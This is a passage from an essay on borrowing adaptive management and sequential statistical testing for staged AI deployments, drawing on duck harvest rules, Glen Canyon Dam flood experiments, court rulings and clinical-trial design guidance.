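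Even with the right predictions, overrides slow learning because they bring the models' predictions closer together. If A is right, the shop needs roughly 230 cases without overrides to reach odds of 20 to 1 in A's favour, and roughly 540 if staff override 30% of them at random. The shop needs about 330 assigned cases if a good log lets it update the weights using only the cases the AI finished.

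#### When staff choose the cases

Real overrides are not random, and this matters more than their number. Suppose 30% of cases are hard and staff take over exactly those, again causing harm in 10% of them. Both models now have to specify how the AI does on each kind of case:

| | AI's harm rate, easy cases | AI's harm rate, hard cases | AI's overall harm rate | Predicted rate with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
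| Model A | 1% | 11% | 4% | 3.7% |
| Model B | 5% | 15% | 8% | 6.5% |

The same 10 harms in 200 cases now give A a weight of 0.49, so the shop has learned almost nothing about which model is right. With random overrides, the weight was 0.86. The shop would again do better to look only at the AI's own cases, where the models predict 1% and 5%, but those cases can't test either model's predictions for the hard cases.

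Williams and Brown formally describe partial controllability as a random association between intended and actual actions, and note that some models combine it with environmental variation. Combining the two may be reasonable in duck management, but it would be a mistake when overrides fall mainly on hard cases. An organization that borrows the method therefore also has to model which cases its staff will take over.

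If a manager pauses a whole stage because of harms already in the log, the shop can still update the weights on its models as usual, because her reason for stopping doesn't change the probability of those results under each model. But if she pauses because she has heard that next week's cases will be unusually difficult, the log will contain too many easy weeks. The shop should therefore record the reason for every pause, as it does for every case override.

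### Setting the rules for duck hunting

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management since 1995 to set yearly hunting rules for mallards and other waterfowl. It aims for the largest long-term harvest consistent with population goals in a North American plan. Williams and colleagues point out that the program started with several advantages, including well-developed models, long-running surveys and an established way for federal, state and public interests to take part in decisions.

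Before each season, the agency has an estimate of duck numbers and a set of models, each with a weight. The models differ on how hunting affects yearly survival and on whether ducks reproduce less successfully when there are more of them. The agency chooses the rules that best serve the objective given the models' weights. After the season, it compares new survey data with each model's prediction and updates the weights before the next decision.

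A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the gap between planned and actual hunting matters. Of 100 adult ducks in spring, 80 survive the summer, and by autumn there is one young bird for each surviving adult. The rules are meant to let hunters take 10% of the adults and 20% of the young, which would leave 136 birds. If 75% of those survive the winter, 102 ducks return in spring.

Suppose hunters instead take 13% of the adults and 26% of the young, leaving about 129 birds. Under one model, winter survival stays at 75%, so 97 ducks return. Under another, the remaining birds face less competition for food and 79% survive, so 102 return. A spring count of 97 would support the first model.

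A biologist who assumed that hunters had followed the plan would miss this evidence. She would expect 102 ducks under both models and might attribute the shortfall of five to a hard winter. Williams warns that managers who misstate what they did can misjudge its effect in this way.

The gap between the planned action and what actually happens is probably easier to predict for duck harvests than for AI deployments, because a single manager can end a stage of an AI deployment in an afternoon. A duck harvest depends on many hunters making separate decisions, so past seasons should give a fair idea of how far it will miss its target.

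### When the guides advise against it

Williams and colleagues list nine questions for deciding whether to use adaptive management, such as whether managers can state their objectives and whether they can change course in response to what they learn. If any answer is no, they suggest using another approach. Many agencies skip this step. Williams and Brown concede that adaptive management's record of documented success is rather modest, which they attribute partly to poor monitoring and incomplete use of the method.

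Williams and colleagues recommend adaptive management when uncertainty is high and managers can strongly influence the system. When uncertainty is high but influence is weak, they suggest scenario planning, which prepares for several possible futures. A desk where staff override 90% of cases at random would have weak influence. Models A and B would predict overall harm rates of 9.4% and 9.8%, so the shop would need a very long trial to distinguish the models using those totals.

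#### Irreversible decisions

Adaptive management needs repeated decisions, because otherwise nobody can use what they learn. Removing a dam is the guide's example of a decision that managers make only once. Most AI deployments meet this requirement, since the operator can return to the old system, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does not, because the developer can't recall the copies.

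A deployment may also have lasting effects after it is reversed if staff have lost skills or been dismissed. But other organisations may still learn from a decision that one organisation can't reverse. Williams and colleagues note that removing one dam can inform decisions about the other dams in a watershed. Similarly, if hospitals adopt the same AI one after another, later adopters could learn from earlier ones.

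#### Weak monitoring

Bad monitoring can be worse than slow learning, because it can support the wrong action. If the refund desk hears about only half of the harms its AI causes, a true harm rate of 8% looks like 4%, which is the rate model A predicts. The shop would become more confident in A with every stage.

Monitoring must also keep up with changes in the system. Forest managers may wait decades to see the effect of a decision, while the refund desk learns within a week whether a customer has complained again. An AI that advises on child protection is harder to monitor than the refund desk because harm may take a year or more to appear in hospital records, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

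Ecologists face a similar problem with climate change. The duck models assume that average rainfall has no long-term trend, and a trend would make older evidence less relevant. Williams suggests tracking the causes of change, learning within periods when the system is fairly stable, or preparing strategies for several patterns of change. For AI, learning within stable periods seems the most practical. The operator could freeze the version for each stage and trust the old weights less after an update.

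#### Unacceptable worst cases

The 2009 guide advises caution when the worst result of a test would be unacceptable, such as the extinction of a rare species. Wrongly refusing a refund does not carry that kind of risk, but wrongly renewing a prescription could, which is a good reason for Utah to exclude controlled substances from its pilot.

Williams and colleagues add that rare or fragile resources do not automatically rule out adaptive management. Managers can set thresholds that stop a test before the worst case occurs, or heavily penalize very bad outcomes when comparing actions. They should also consider the risk of doing nothing. If staff cause harm in 10% of cases and an AI would do so in 4%, keeping 1,000 cases from the AI leads to 60 avoidable harms.

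These safeguards work best for harms that build up gradually. A threshold gives little protection against a catastrophic cyberattack, because the first logged event may be the one the operator had to prevent. For such risks, testing the AI in isolation before deployment makes more sense than learning from deployment. The risk of doing nothing still counts, but it has to be large to justify learning from deployment in these cases.

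### What writers on AI governance have borrowed

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) refer to adaptive management by name in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They argue that AI is hard to predict because small changes can have large effects and failures can spread between connected systems, so the institutions that govern it should respond to feedback while keeping their broader goals. Reuel and Undheim (2024) also borrow from environmental policy in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*. They contrast traditional regulation, which they consider slow, static and limited to a few actors, with adaptive regulation that is fast, changing and open to many.

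Both papers mostly concern what the Interior guides treat as the slower loop, in which people revise the rules and institutions themselves. They differ on how much to specify beforehand. Reuel and Undheim criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining "systemic risk" by the amount of computing used to train a model, and suggest that the law could have set criteria for revisiting this definition. Kolt and colleagues observe that major frameworks rarely specify what information would lead to a change. They think this may be an advantage, because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency.

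Kolt and colleagues also question whether regulators can always safely wait for evidence. If harm spreads rapidly, each delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of early precautions may grow only steadily. They suggest, for example, that regulators might tighten safety standards after interim results from adversarial testing instead of waiting for the final ones. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but regulators would still need a way to find out later whether the precaution worked.

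The more technical parts of adaptive management, such as competing models, weights and designed experiments, would help with that, but Kolt and colleagues do not propose them. Reuel and Undheim say more about dividing up the work, but for very uncertain situations they advise trying measures and quickly revising any that prove counterproductive. Unless regulators first predict what each measure will do, this is closer to trial and error.

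Utah could make such predictions before its prescription pilot enters the second phase. One model might predict that a physician's advance approval prevents three problems per 100 renewals, and another that it prevents none. If the state ran the randomised comparison suggested earlier, it could update the weight on each model as results arrived and use those weights to decide whether to drop the approval requirement for everyone.

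## What happened when dam operators could call off planned experiments?

Glen Canyon Dam controls the flow of the Colorado River into the Grand Canyon, and the US government has run an adaptive management programme there since 1997. In December 2016 the government adopted a 20-year plan of experiments with measurable triggers for starting them, but kept the right to call any of them off. Models forecast that conditions would suit an artificial flood in about three autumns out of four. In the almost ten years to late October 2026, managers released one autumn flood and one spring flood.

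### Floods that rebuild sandbars

The dam traps the sand that the river used to carry into the canyon. Most new sand now comes from the Paria and the Little Colorado, two tributaries that join the river below the dam. Without new sand, the canyon's sandbars erode. They provide habitat for wildlife, campsites for rafters and protection for archaeological sites. A high-flow release imitates the old snowmelt floods, which lifted sand from the riverbed and left it on the banks.

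The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* (2016) allows releases of 31,500 to 45,000 cubic feet per second, compared with the river's average flow of 10,000 to 13,000 in a typical year. A release usually lasts up to four days, and managers make up for it by releasing less in other months. The main drawback is lost electricity generation, because some of the water leaves through tubes without turbines.

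A flood also washes sand downstream permanently, so the trigger depends on how much sand the river has received. Suppose the Paria brings in 800,000 tonnes of sand during a season and ordinary flows carry away 300,000. A flood can then remove up to 500,000 tonnes without leaving the river with less sand than it had at the start of the season. Scientists use a model to find the largest and longest flood that stays within this limit, and the trigger is met if one exists.

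### From a trigger to a decision

When a trigger is met, a planning team holds a series of meetings to consider how a flood would affect endangered fish, tribal concerns, hydropower, recreation and other resources. The team includes several federal agencies, the government body that sells the power, and representatives of the seven states that share the river. It tries to agree on a recommendation, but the Secretary of the Interior has "sole discretion" over what happens in any given year.

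The 2016 plan was meant to "strike a balance between identifying specific experiments and providing flexibility". The Interior Department considered a formal experimental design, with controls and repeated tests under set conditions, but rejected it as impractical. Its reasons included the river's complexity, natural swings in flow and temperature, risks to an endangered fish and conflicts between the river's users. It also expected the answers to be of little use in its decisions.

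The plan's conditions for ending an experiment, which it calls "off-ramps", are much less exact than its triggers. Managers can stop the floods for good if the floods fail to build sandbars or cause "unacceptable adverse impacts" over the long term. They can also skip a flood for a single year if they foresee such impacts in the short term. The plan sets no number for what counts as unacceptable. A few off-ramps are more specific, such as the one that lets managers end flows meant to reduce trout numbers if these have little or no effect after at least three tests.

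The Bureau of Reclamation's *Supplement to the 2016 Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* (2024) reduced the drawbacks of postponing a flood. The bureau, which operates the dam, had counted sand separately for spring and autumn. It now counts sand over a full year starting in July, and can carry unused sand into the next period. But the Secretary still decides whether to start or end each experiment.

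### The floods that ran and the ones that didn't

Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* lists six high-flow releases since a standing procedure for them began in 2012. Five took place in November, in 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018. The sixth, in April 2023, was the first in spring under that procedure. Since then, managers have considered several more experiments and called them off:

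| Planned for | Proposal | Official reason for not running it |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Flood of 40,400 cubic feet per second for 72 hours | None in the bureau's later summary |
| Spring 2025 | Flood of 41,900 for 60 hours | None in the bureau's later summary |
| Autumn 2025 | Flood of 33,000 for 27 hours | Lapse in government funding |
| Summer 2026 | Cool water to stop invasive fish from breeding | Loss of hydropower |

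The first two rows come from the Bureau of Reclamation's slides *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2025), which call these decisions deferments. An earlier high-flow release had damaged the dam's outlet tubes, which may have contributed to the decisions.

Planners changed the autumn 2025 proposal before managers dropped it. On 18 September, the draft was for a flood of 40,000 cubic feet per second over 22 hours. Ten days later, with two of the dam's generating units out of service, it was for 33,000 over 27 hours. The second version would have used almost the same amount of water, but its peak was about a sixth lower. If the flood had gone ahead, a maintenance problem would have partly determined the experimental treatment.

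There was also enough sand for a flood in spring 2026, but none took place. KUNC's *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* (2026) attributes this to the administration's wish to protect power generation. KUNC reported in September that experts thought a flood that autumn was highly unlikely. At an August meeting, the bureau's regional director, Wayne Pullan, asked participants what they could do if the administration would not allow high-flow experiments, "at least for a while".

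### What the completed experiments showed

The floods seem to work, but there have been too few of them. A Bureau of Reclamation (2026) summary of a February 2026 meeting says that the floods generally added sand to the bars, but that sand high on the banks was declining because floods were infrequent and erosion continued. AI produced the summary, which carries a warning about errors, but other evidence is consistent with it. According to KUNC, a federal hydrologist presented data in August showing that a typical sandbar was smaller than in 2016. Researchers still lack data on how a flood's size and length affect the result.

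The effect on trout is less clear. After a spring flood in 2008, the number of young trout rose sharply, which worried managers because trout compete with and eat the humpback chub, a protected native fish. The autumn floods of 2012 to 2014 produced little or no increase. The season could explain the difference, but so could the food supply or the number of adult trout in 2008. Planners at the U.S. Department of the Interior wanted to repeat the spring flood early in the 20-year period to find out. The repeat didn't happen until 2023, 15 years after the original, and the river had changed a good deal by then.

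Another experiment, by contrast, ran more often than planned. Many river insects lay their eggs at the waterline, and the eggs dry out if the water drops, so managers kept the flow steady at weekends to help more eggs survive. The plan had called for two or three repeats, with no trigger, but managers ran the experiment in four summers (2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022). Bureau of Reclamation findings from the first three summers suggest that caddisflies became more abundant along the river. Midges did not, although scientists had predicted that they would. Managers had designed the experiment to limit the loss of hydropower, which probably helped it continue.

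### Calling off the cool water

Smallmouth bass live in the warm upper layer of Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam. As the lake shrinks, this layer reaches the turbine intakes, and some of the bass survive the trip through the dam. They can breed in the river below if it is warm enough, and they eat humpback chub. In 2024 and 2025, the bureau mixed in cold water from deeper in the lake when the river was above 60°F (15.5°C) for three days in a row at a chosen point downstream.

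Officials say this prevented the bass from spawning in both years. The evidence is encouraging, but the bureau had also altered a backwater below the dam, and crews were removing bass by hand. No comparable stretch of river went without the cold water, so it is hard to say how much each measure contributed.

Replacing the lost electricity cost $19 million in 2024. In 2025 the bureau started later and cooled a shorter stretch of river, which cut the cost to about $6 million. *The river that supplies 40 million Americans is down to 23%* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) gives an estimate of around $25 million for 2026. *Feds nix Grand Canyon fish protection flows* reports that the government's power seller thought the cost could reach $40 million.

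By 6 August, the river had regularly exceeded the temperature threshold for more than a month, according to Associated Press' *Officials will not release cool water from Colorado River* (2026). That day, Pullan told the programme's advisers by email that there would be no cool-water release, "due to significant hydropower generation concerns under already strained system conditions".

The decision may have been reasonable. Lake Powell was less than a quarter full after the worst snowpack on record, and customers of the utilities that buy the dam's power were already paying more. The 2016 plan also listed hydropower among the things to consider before any experiment, so the government had reserved the right to cancel this one. But a field supervisor at the US Fish and Wildlife Service had warned that going without cool water meant giving up on the chub's recovery.

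The cancellation left 2026 without treatment, but that year is hard to compare with 2024 and 2025 because the river below Lake Powell was the warmest since the dam's completion. If the bass multiply, the cause could be the missing cold water or the unusual heat. Crews also planned to increase bass removal, which could hide some of the effect of the cancellation.

### What the cancellations did to learning

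Managers tend to run floods when water is plentiful, and they had favourable water conditions for the one in 2023. The years with floods therefore differ from the years without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger is met in ten years, six of them ordinary and four dry, and that sandbars change as follows:

| | Ordinary year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Without a flood | −5% | −8% |
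| With a flood | +5% | −4% |
| Effect of the flood | 10 points | 4 points |

If managers release a flood in every ordinary year and cancel it in every dry one, the record shows sandbars growing by 5% in flood years and shrinking by 8% in the others, an apparent effect of 13 points. The true effect is 10 points in ordinary years and 4 in dry ones, or an average of 7.6 over all ten years. A manager deciding whether to release a flood in a dry year needs the 4-point figure, which the record does not provide.

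Jack Schmidt, who has studied the river for four decades, told KUNC that everything about its management was "developed in a world of full reservoirs". But most future decisions will probably concern a low reservoir.

When operators override some assignments in a randomised trial, an analyst can still compare the groups as assigned. This isn't possible at Glen Canyon because the trigger for a flood depends on storms over the Paria, not random assignment. Years that meet the trigger therefore differ from years that don't. Counting every triggered year as a flood year, even when operators called the flood off, would dilute the estimated effect without making the comparison fair.

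The trigger also does not guarantee a test. U.S. Department of the Interior models predicted enough sand for an autumn flood in about 77% of years, which would be about seven of the nine autumns from 2017 to 2025, but managers released a flood in only one. Some of the gap may come from less sand than expected, but in 2024 and 2025 there was enough sand and managers still did not release a flood. A study planned around the forecast would have had far less data than expected.

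Even when experiments do run, their effects can be hard to separate. The plan allows a spring flood, which may increase trout numbers, and later in the same year a set of flows meant to reduce them. If there are few young trout that autumn, the second treatment may have worked, or the flood may never have had much effect. The planners recognised this problem but did not expect it to limit learning over 20 years. That was optimistic even with regular floods, because separating the two effects requires years with only one of the treatments.

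#### A cancellation that may have cost little

The autumn 2025 flood gives a better reason to let operators cancel experiments. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program*, the planning team recommended against the flood mainly because the lapse in funding had limited staffing and monitoring of the results. A flood might still have built up the beaches, but it would have used up sand and some hydropower, and scientists would have learned much less from it than usual. Under the 2024 rules, the unused sand could count towards a spring flood.

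As an experiment, the flood was probably worth postponing, though the argument for doing so is weaker because the spring flood did not follow. Each postponement since 2024 may have had a good reason, but together they have left researchers without a new flood to study for more than three years.

Heavy rain partly substituted for a planned flood in October 2026, when it raised the river to at least 21,000 cubic feet per second. KJZZ's *Heavy rain boosts Colorado River in Grand Canyon to highest water level* (2026) reports that this was the river's highest flow since the 2023 release and may have moved some sediment. But the flow was only two thirds that of the smallest planned flood. Debris from an earlier flash flood had dammed the river near a popular gauge, which made the flow look more than twice as large as it was. Scientists can learn something from this event, but they could not choose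 its size or prepare their measurements.

### How often does adaptive management get as far as an experiment?

Glen Canyon has done better than many programmes because it has at least run several large experiments. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems*, reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in. Only seven led to large-scale experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed, with adequate controls and replication. Many of the others disappeared or got stuck endlessly refining their models.

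Walters blamed managers' belief that experiments were too expensive or too risky for sensitive species, and the added cost of monitoring. Walters also blamed some researchers and managers for seeing experiments as a threat to their existing work, and said that proposals exposed conflicts over what people wanted from a river. In the 2026 dispute over cool water, the two sides disagreed mainly about how much more people should pay for electricity to help fish, so better statistics would not have settled it either.

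Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) reviewed the wider literature in *Adaptive management of biological systems*. They found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which only 61 claimed to put it into practice. These described 54 projects, and only 13 of the projects had published supporting monitoring data. The count probably understates how much useful work goes on, because an agency may learn from a project without publishing anything. Still, people seem to write about adaptive management far more often than they carry it out.

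### When plans without binding triggers go to court

American courts have had to decide whether an agency can rely on a promise to monitor and respond if nobody is required to respond. The best-known case is *NRDC v. Kempthorne* (2007), about the delta smelt, a small threatened fish in California. Large pumps that send water to farms and cities can kill it. The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that the pumping would not jeopardise the species, partly because a group of biologists would meet when certain warning signs appeared and could recommend changes. Managers were free to reject those recommendations.

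The federal court ruled against the Service. It accepted that agencies may use adaptive management, but found that this process guaranteed only meetings and recommendations, not definite or enforceable action to protect the fish. The Glen Canyon process has much the same structure, with a measurable trigger, an expert team and an official who can say no.

A court might still not order a flood. The smelt case turned on the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species, and a vague promise can't support that conclusion. The National Environmental Policy Act mostly requires agencies to study and disclose the effects of their decisions, and gives them more discretion. In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), an appeals court accepted the use of an adaptive plan under that law for a gas project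 in Wyoming.

*Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2010) surveyed the federal cases and concluded that agencies usually practise a stripped-down version of adaptive management, "a/m-lite", that looks more like improvised contingency planning than learning by experiment. Their follow-up, *Judging adaptive management practices of U.S. agencies* (2016), extended the survey to opinions published before 2015. It found that courts most criticised unclear objectives, a lack of monitoring thresholds, and the failure to define what action to take when a threshold is reached. Plans that end up in court are probably weaker than average, so the survey can't show how common these faults are in general.

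By this standard, Glen Canyon's flood plan is strong on objectives and thresholds but weak on the action that follows. Utah's prescription pilot is weaker on thresholds because it doesn't define "consistent safety" with a number. These rulings would not bind an AI company, because neither environmental law gives it a comparable duty. They are useful mainly because they show which promises an outsider could check.

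### How AI services differ from dams

The dam and the refund desk differ most in how often they can repeat an experiment. There is one river below Glen Canyon Dam, and a flood affects all of it. Based on the forecasts, there would be only about 15 autumn floods and five spring ones in 20 years, even if every trigger led to a flood. Cancelling one loses a noticeable share of all the evidence the experiment can produce. The refund desk can assign thousands of requests in a week, so it can still learn a good deal after losing some of them to overrides.

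Most of the Interior Department's reasons for rejecting a formal design therefore apply only weakly to the refund desk. The shop can't control its customers, just as the department can't control the weather, but random assignment lets the shop run a formal experiment without that control.

Staff running an AI service can also reschedule an experiment sooner than dam operators can. A stage they postpone on Monday can start on Thursday, while a missed experimental flood may have to wait six months for the next season. However, AI systems change faster than rivers, so if a company postpones a test for six months, the result may apply to a model that nobody uses any more.

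Decisions about a whole rollout are more like decisions about dam experiments. A company may handle millions of cases but make only a few decisions a year to launch, pause or withdraw a model. Even OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o are a very small sample. If managers go ahead only when conditions look good, the record of completed launches will be as selective as the record of completed floods. A stepped-wedge rollout across many sites reduces this problem, because the other sites can keep running when one pauses.

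## Must the experimental design be fixed in advance?

The Interior Department rejected a formal experimental design for Glen Canyon as impractical. The operator of an AI system has an easier choice because it can fix some parts of the design and leave others open. It must choose the estimand and the outcome measures before seeing any results. It can change the sample size and the stopping time later, even if it hadn't planned to, as long as it uses a suitable statistical test. If it changes the AI's share of cases or the AI itself, it must keep careful records, and these changes sometimes alter what the result means.

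| Component | What goes wrong if it changes midway | Known repair |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The shop can pick the question with the most pleasing answer | None afterwards; it can choose from a list it wrote beforehand |
| Outcome measures | With enough measures, one will look good by chance | Correct for the number of measures, or test a new one on new cases |
| Assignment probabilities | Changes over time look like effects of the AI | Compare the groups within each period |
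| Sample size | Early results influence how much data the shop collects | A planned rule, or the conditional-error method |
| Stopping time | Each look at the data adds a chance of a false alarm | Stricter thresholds, or an anytime-valid test |
| AI version | The average may describe no version that anyone uses | Analyse each version separately, or test the updating process as a whole |

### Looking at the results more than once

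Suppose the AI at the refund desk makes no difference to harm, and the shop tests for a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shop tests once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. If it tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. With ten evenly spaced tests, it is about 19%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated such probabilities for several kinds of data in 1969.

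The measured difference drifts up and down by chance as requests come in, and each look is another chance to find it past the significance threshold when there is no real effect. Five separate experiments would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The figure for five looks at one experiment is lower because each look includes all the earlier data.

Miller reports in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* that at least one software testing framework automatically stops experiments at the first significant result, which he calls "a statistical abomination". A manager who checks a dashboard every morning and can end the rollout does much the same thing informally.

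But the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* points out that if no one looks at the data during a trial, patients may keep receiving an inferior treatment after the data could have shown that it was inferior.

### Stricter thresholds for planned looks

The simplest fix is to require stronger evidence at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that with ten looks, a significance threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. He also wanted researchers to state the number and timing of the looks in the trial's protocol.

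This is a group-sequential design, and the thresholds don't have to be equal. O'Brien and Fleming's widely used version is very strict early on and relaxes later. With five looks, chance alone would produce a result that meets the first threshold in about one in 200,000 experiments. The threshold loosens to 0.8% at the third look and 4.1% at the last. The early looks barely tighten the shop's final threshold, but only a very large effect will stop the experiment early.

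Alpha-spending makes the timing more flexible. The shop decides how much of its 5% to use at each look. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) extends this approach to experiments with no planned end, for example by dividing the 5% in a geometric series. The shop could use 2.5% on the first look, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous amount on each later look. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the experiment runs, but the tenth look gets only about 0.005%.

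These thresholds control false alarms but don't correct the estimated effect size. An experiment that stops when results look extreme tends to exaggerate the effect, so the analyst also needs an adjusted estimate.

### Changes planned beforehand

In an adaptive design, researchers may change more than the stopping time, but they list the possible changes before the trial starts. ICH has drafted a common guideline for drug trials of this type, and the US FDA published the draft as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft does not cover unplanned changes.

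The refund desk could plan to revise its sample size halfway through the experiment. It needs about 14,000 requests in each group to detect a fall in the harm rate from 10% to 9%. If harm turns out to occur in about 15% of all requests, the desk needs about 19,500 in each group to detect a one-point fall. The shop can tell whether it needs the larger sample from the two groups' combined harm rate, without learning which group is doing better. E20 recommends this kind of blinded review, although some tests still need a correction afterwards.

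The shop might also want a larger sample if staff override the AI more often than expected. Enlarging the sample for this reason is riskier, because overrides happen only in the AI's group and probably increase when the AI does badly. The override rate can therefore reveal something about the result.

If the shop looks at the effect itself before choosing the new sample size and then runs the ordinary test, the false alarm rate can more than double. One way to prevent this is to set in advance how much weight the final test will give to the data from before and after the look, regardless of how much data each part ends up containing.

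#### Leaving room for judgement

A planned rule does not have to bind the people who apply it. E20 describes a trial planned to continue with the more effective of two doses. If the doses prove equally effective but the higher one raises an unexpected safety concern, researchers should be able to choose the lower one. E20 recommends using statistical methods that allow such departures and naming in the plan the factors that could justify them.

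It also recommends "nonbinding" rules for stopping a trial that seems unlikely to succeed. Researchers can ignore a nonbinding rule without increasing the chance of a false alarm. A binding rule makes the final test slightly easier to pass, but the test loses its guarantee against false alarms if researchers continue when the rule requires them to stop.

#### Who sees the results

If staff hear during the experiment that the AI is doing badly, they may override it more, which changes the treatment the AI's group receives. E20 therefore advises that only an independent committee and its statisticians see results by group. Even a revised sample size can reveal the results to someone who knows the formula used to revise it.

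E20 warns that adaptive designs may not suit trials that enrol people quickly compared with the time needed to measure the outcome. If the shop handles 5,000 requests a week and counts repeat complaints within seven days, it will handle about 5,000 more requests while it waits for the outcomes it needs for any interim decision.

E20 still appears to be a draft. ICH endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA labels its September 2025 version "Not for implementation". The European regulator, EMA, has since compiled objections and suggestions for the drafting group in its *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, on the June 2026 assembly, reports that ICH adopted a different guideline in final form. The next assembly is in November. Until then, regional guidance such as EMA's *Reflection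 paper on methodological issues in confirmatory clinical trials* (2007) remains valid.

### Changes nobody planned

*A general statistical principle for changing a design any time* (Müller and Schäfer, 2004) describes a method for making changes that researchers did not foresee. For example, they can alter the remaining sample size or add an early look at the data without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

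Before changing the design, the shop calculates the conditional error, which is the chance, given the data so far, that the original design would end in a significant result if the AI had no effect. The shop can then replace the rest of the experiment with any design whose chance of a false alarm is no higher than the conditional error.

Suppose the shop planned 14,000 requests in each group and a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring the AI better than staff. Halfway through, harm has occurred in 10% of the staff's requests and 9.5% of the AI's, a difference of 1.0 standard errors. Call this z₁, and call the same measure for the second half z₂. The original test would combine them as

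z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

and declare the AI better if z exceeded 1.96. With z₁ at 1.0, z₂ would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 − 1.0 = 1.77, which happens by chance 3.8% of the time.

The shop may therefore enlarge the second half from 7,000 to 28,000 requests per group and test those requests alone at the 3.8% level. If the AI reduces harm by half a percentage point, the larger sample raises the chance of detecting the reduction from 22% to 59%.

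The method works because the conditional errors average 2.5% over all the ways the first half could have turned out. A shop that saw no difference at halfway would have a conditional error of only 0.3% for the second half. But calculating the conditional error requires an exact original design, so a shop that never wrote down its sample size or its test can't use the method.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

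With an anytime-valid test, the analyst doesn't have to plan when to look at the data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain such tests through betting in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022). The analyst starts with €1 and bets against the claim she wants to test, on terms that would be fair if the claim were true. If she makes a lot of money, the claim is probably false.

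Let E_t be her money after t cases. If the claim is true, and her money can never fall below zero, Ville's inequality says that for any c above 1:

P(E_t reaches c at any time) ≤ 1/c

If she had a better than 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20, she could stop there and average more than €1, which is impossible with fair bets. So if the shop rejects the claim once E reaches 20, its false alarm rate is at most 5%, no matter how often it checks.

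#### A worked example

Suppose the shop accepts serious mistakes, such as paying a refund into a stranger's account, in at most 1% of the AI's requests. It worries that the true rate is 2%. Each mistake is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it multiplies E by 2. Each request without a mistake multiplies E by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The bet is fair if the true rate is 1%, because the average multiplier is

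0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

After 400 requests with 10 mistakes, E is 2¹⁰ × (0.98/0.99)³⁹⁰ = 19.5, just below the threshold. With 12 mistakes, E is 79.7, so the shop can reject the claim that the rate is at most 1%.

*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) shows that when the experiment stops, the analyst may multiply the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. A near miss like an E of 19.5 would then lead to rejection almost 98% of the time. The 5% guarantee still holds, but few managers would want to explain that the decision depended partly on a random draw.

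Being free to stop at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. If the true rate is 2%, a conventional test with one look at 800 requests has about an 80% chance of detecting the problem. The anytime-valid test detects it by that point about two times in three, but it can continue past 800 requests, and it needs about 830 on average to detect the problem.

The test's power also depends on choosing a good alternative. If the true rate is 1.3%, an analyst who bets on 2% will tend to lose money, so she will probably never detect the excess. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) similarly warns that a valid test can have no power if its threshold does not suit its evidence measure.

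This example compares the AI with a fixed standard. To compare it with staff, the shop can pair each AI request with a staff request from the same hour and look only at pairs where exactly one request ended in harm. If the AI makes no difference, the harmful request in each of these pairs is equally likely to be the AI's or the staff's. An analyst who bets that two thirds will be the AI's multiplies E by 4/3 for each AI harm and by 2/3 for each staff harm. If 22 of 30 harms are the AI's, E is about 22.

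#### Why the choice of cases still matters

Ville's inequality holds no matter when the shop stops. A manager can pause the stage on a hunch, resume a month later and continue multiplying from the last value of E. But the inequality assumes that the analyst places each bet before she knows the outcome and counts every bet.

Dropping overridden cases afterwards breaks that assumption. If 400 requests contain 8 serious mistakes, E is 4.8. If the analyst then leaves out 150 overridden requests because they ended well, E rises to 21.9 and the shop wrongly concludes that the AI makes too many serious mistakes. Dropping cases can also hide a problem. If the 400 requests contain 12 serious mistakes, E is 79.7, but leaving out 40 overridden requests that contain 5 of those mistakes reduces it to 3.6.

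The shop could decide to skip each overridden request at the moment of the override, before anyone knows its outcome. The false alarm rate would then be valid, but only for a claim about requests that staff leave to the AI, which are mostly the easy ones. The shop also has to follow up the requests that were open when it stopped. Otherwise a manager who knows that several of them will end badly can keep those outcomes out of the data by stopping today.

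Choosing the outcome after seeing the results also makes false alarms more likely. If the shop calculates E for five outcomes and reports whichever reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 25%. The shop can instead require the average of the five values to reach 20. This is valid because dividing money between fair bets is itself a fair bet. If four of the values are close to zero, the fifth must then reach about 100.

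### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Many Bayesian statisticians think the stopping rule is irrelevant to what the data mean. Anscombe (1963) took this position in *Sequential Medical Trials*, on the condition that researchers report all their observations fairly. He was responding to Peter Armitage, who wanted to control the error rates of trials.

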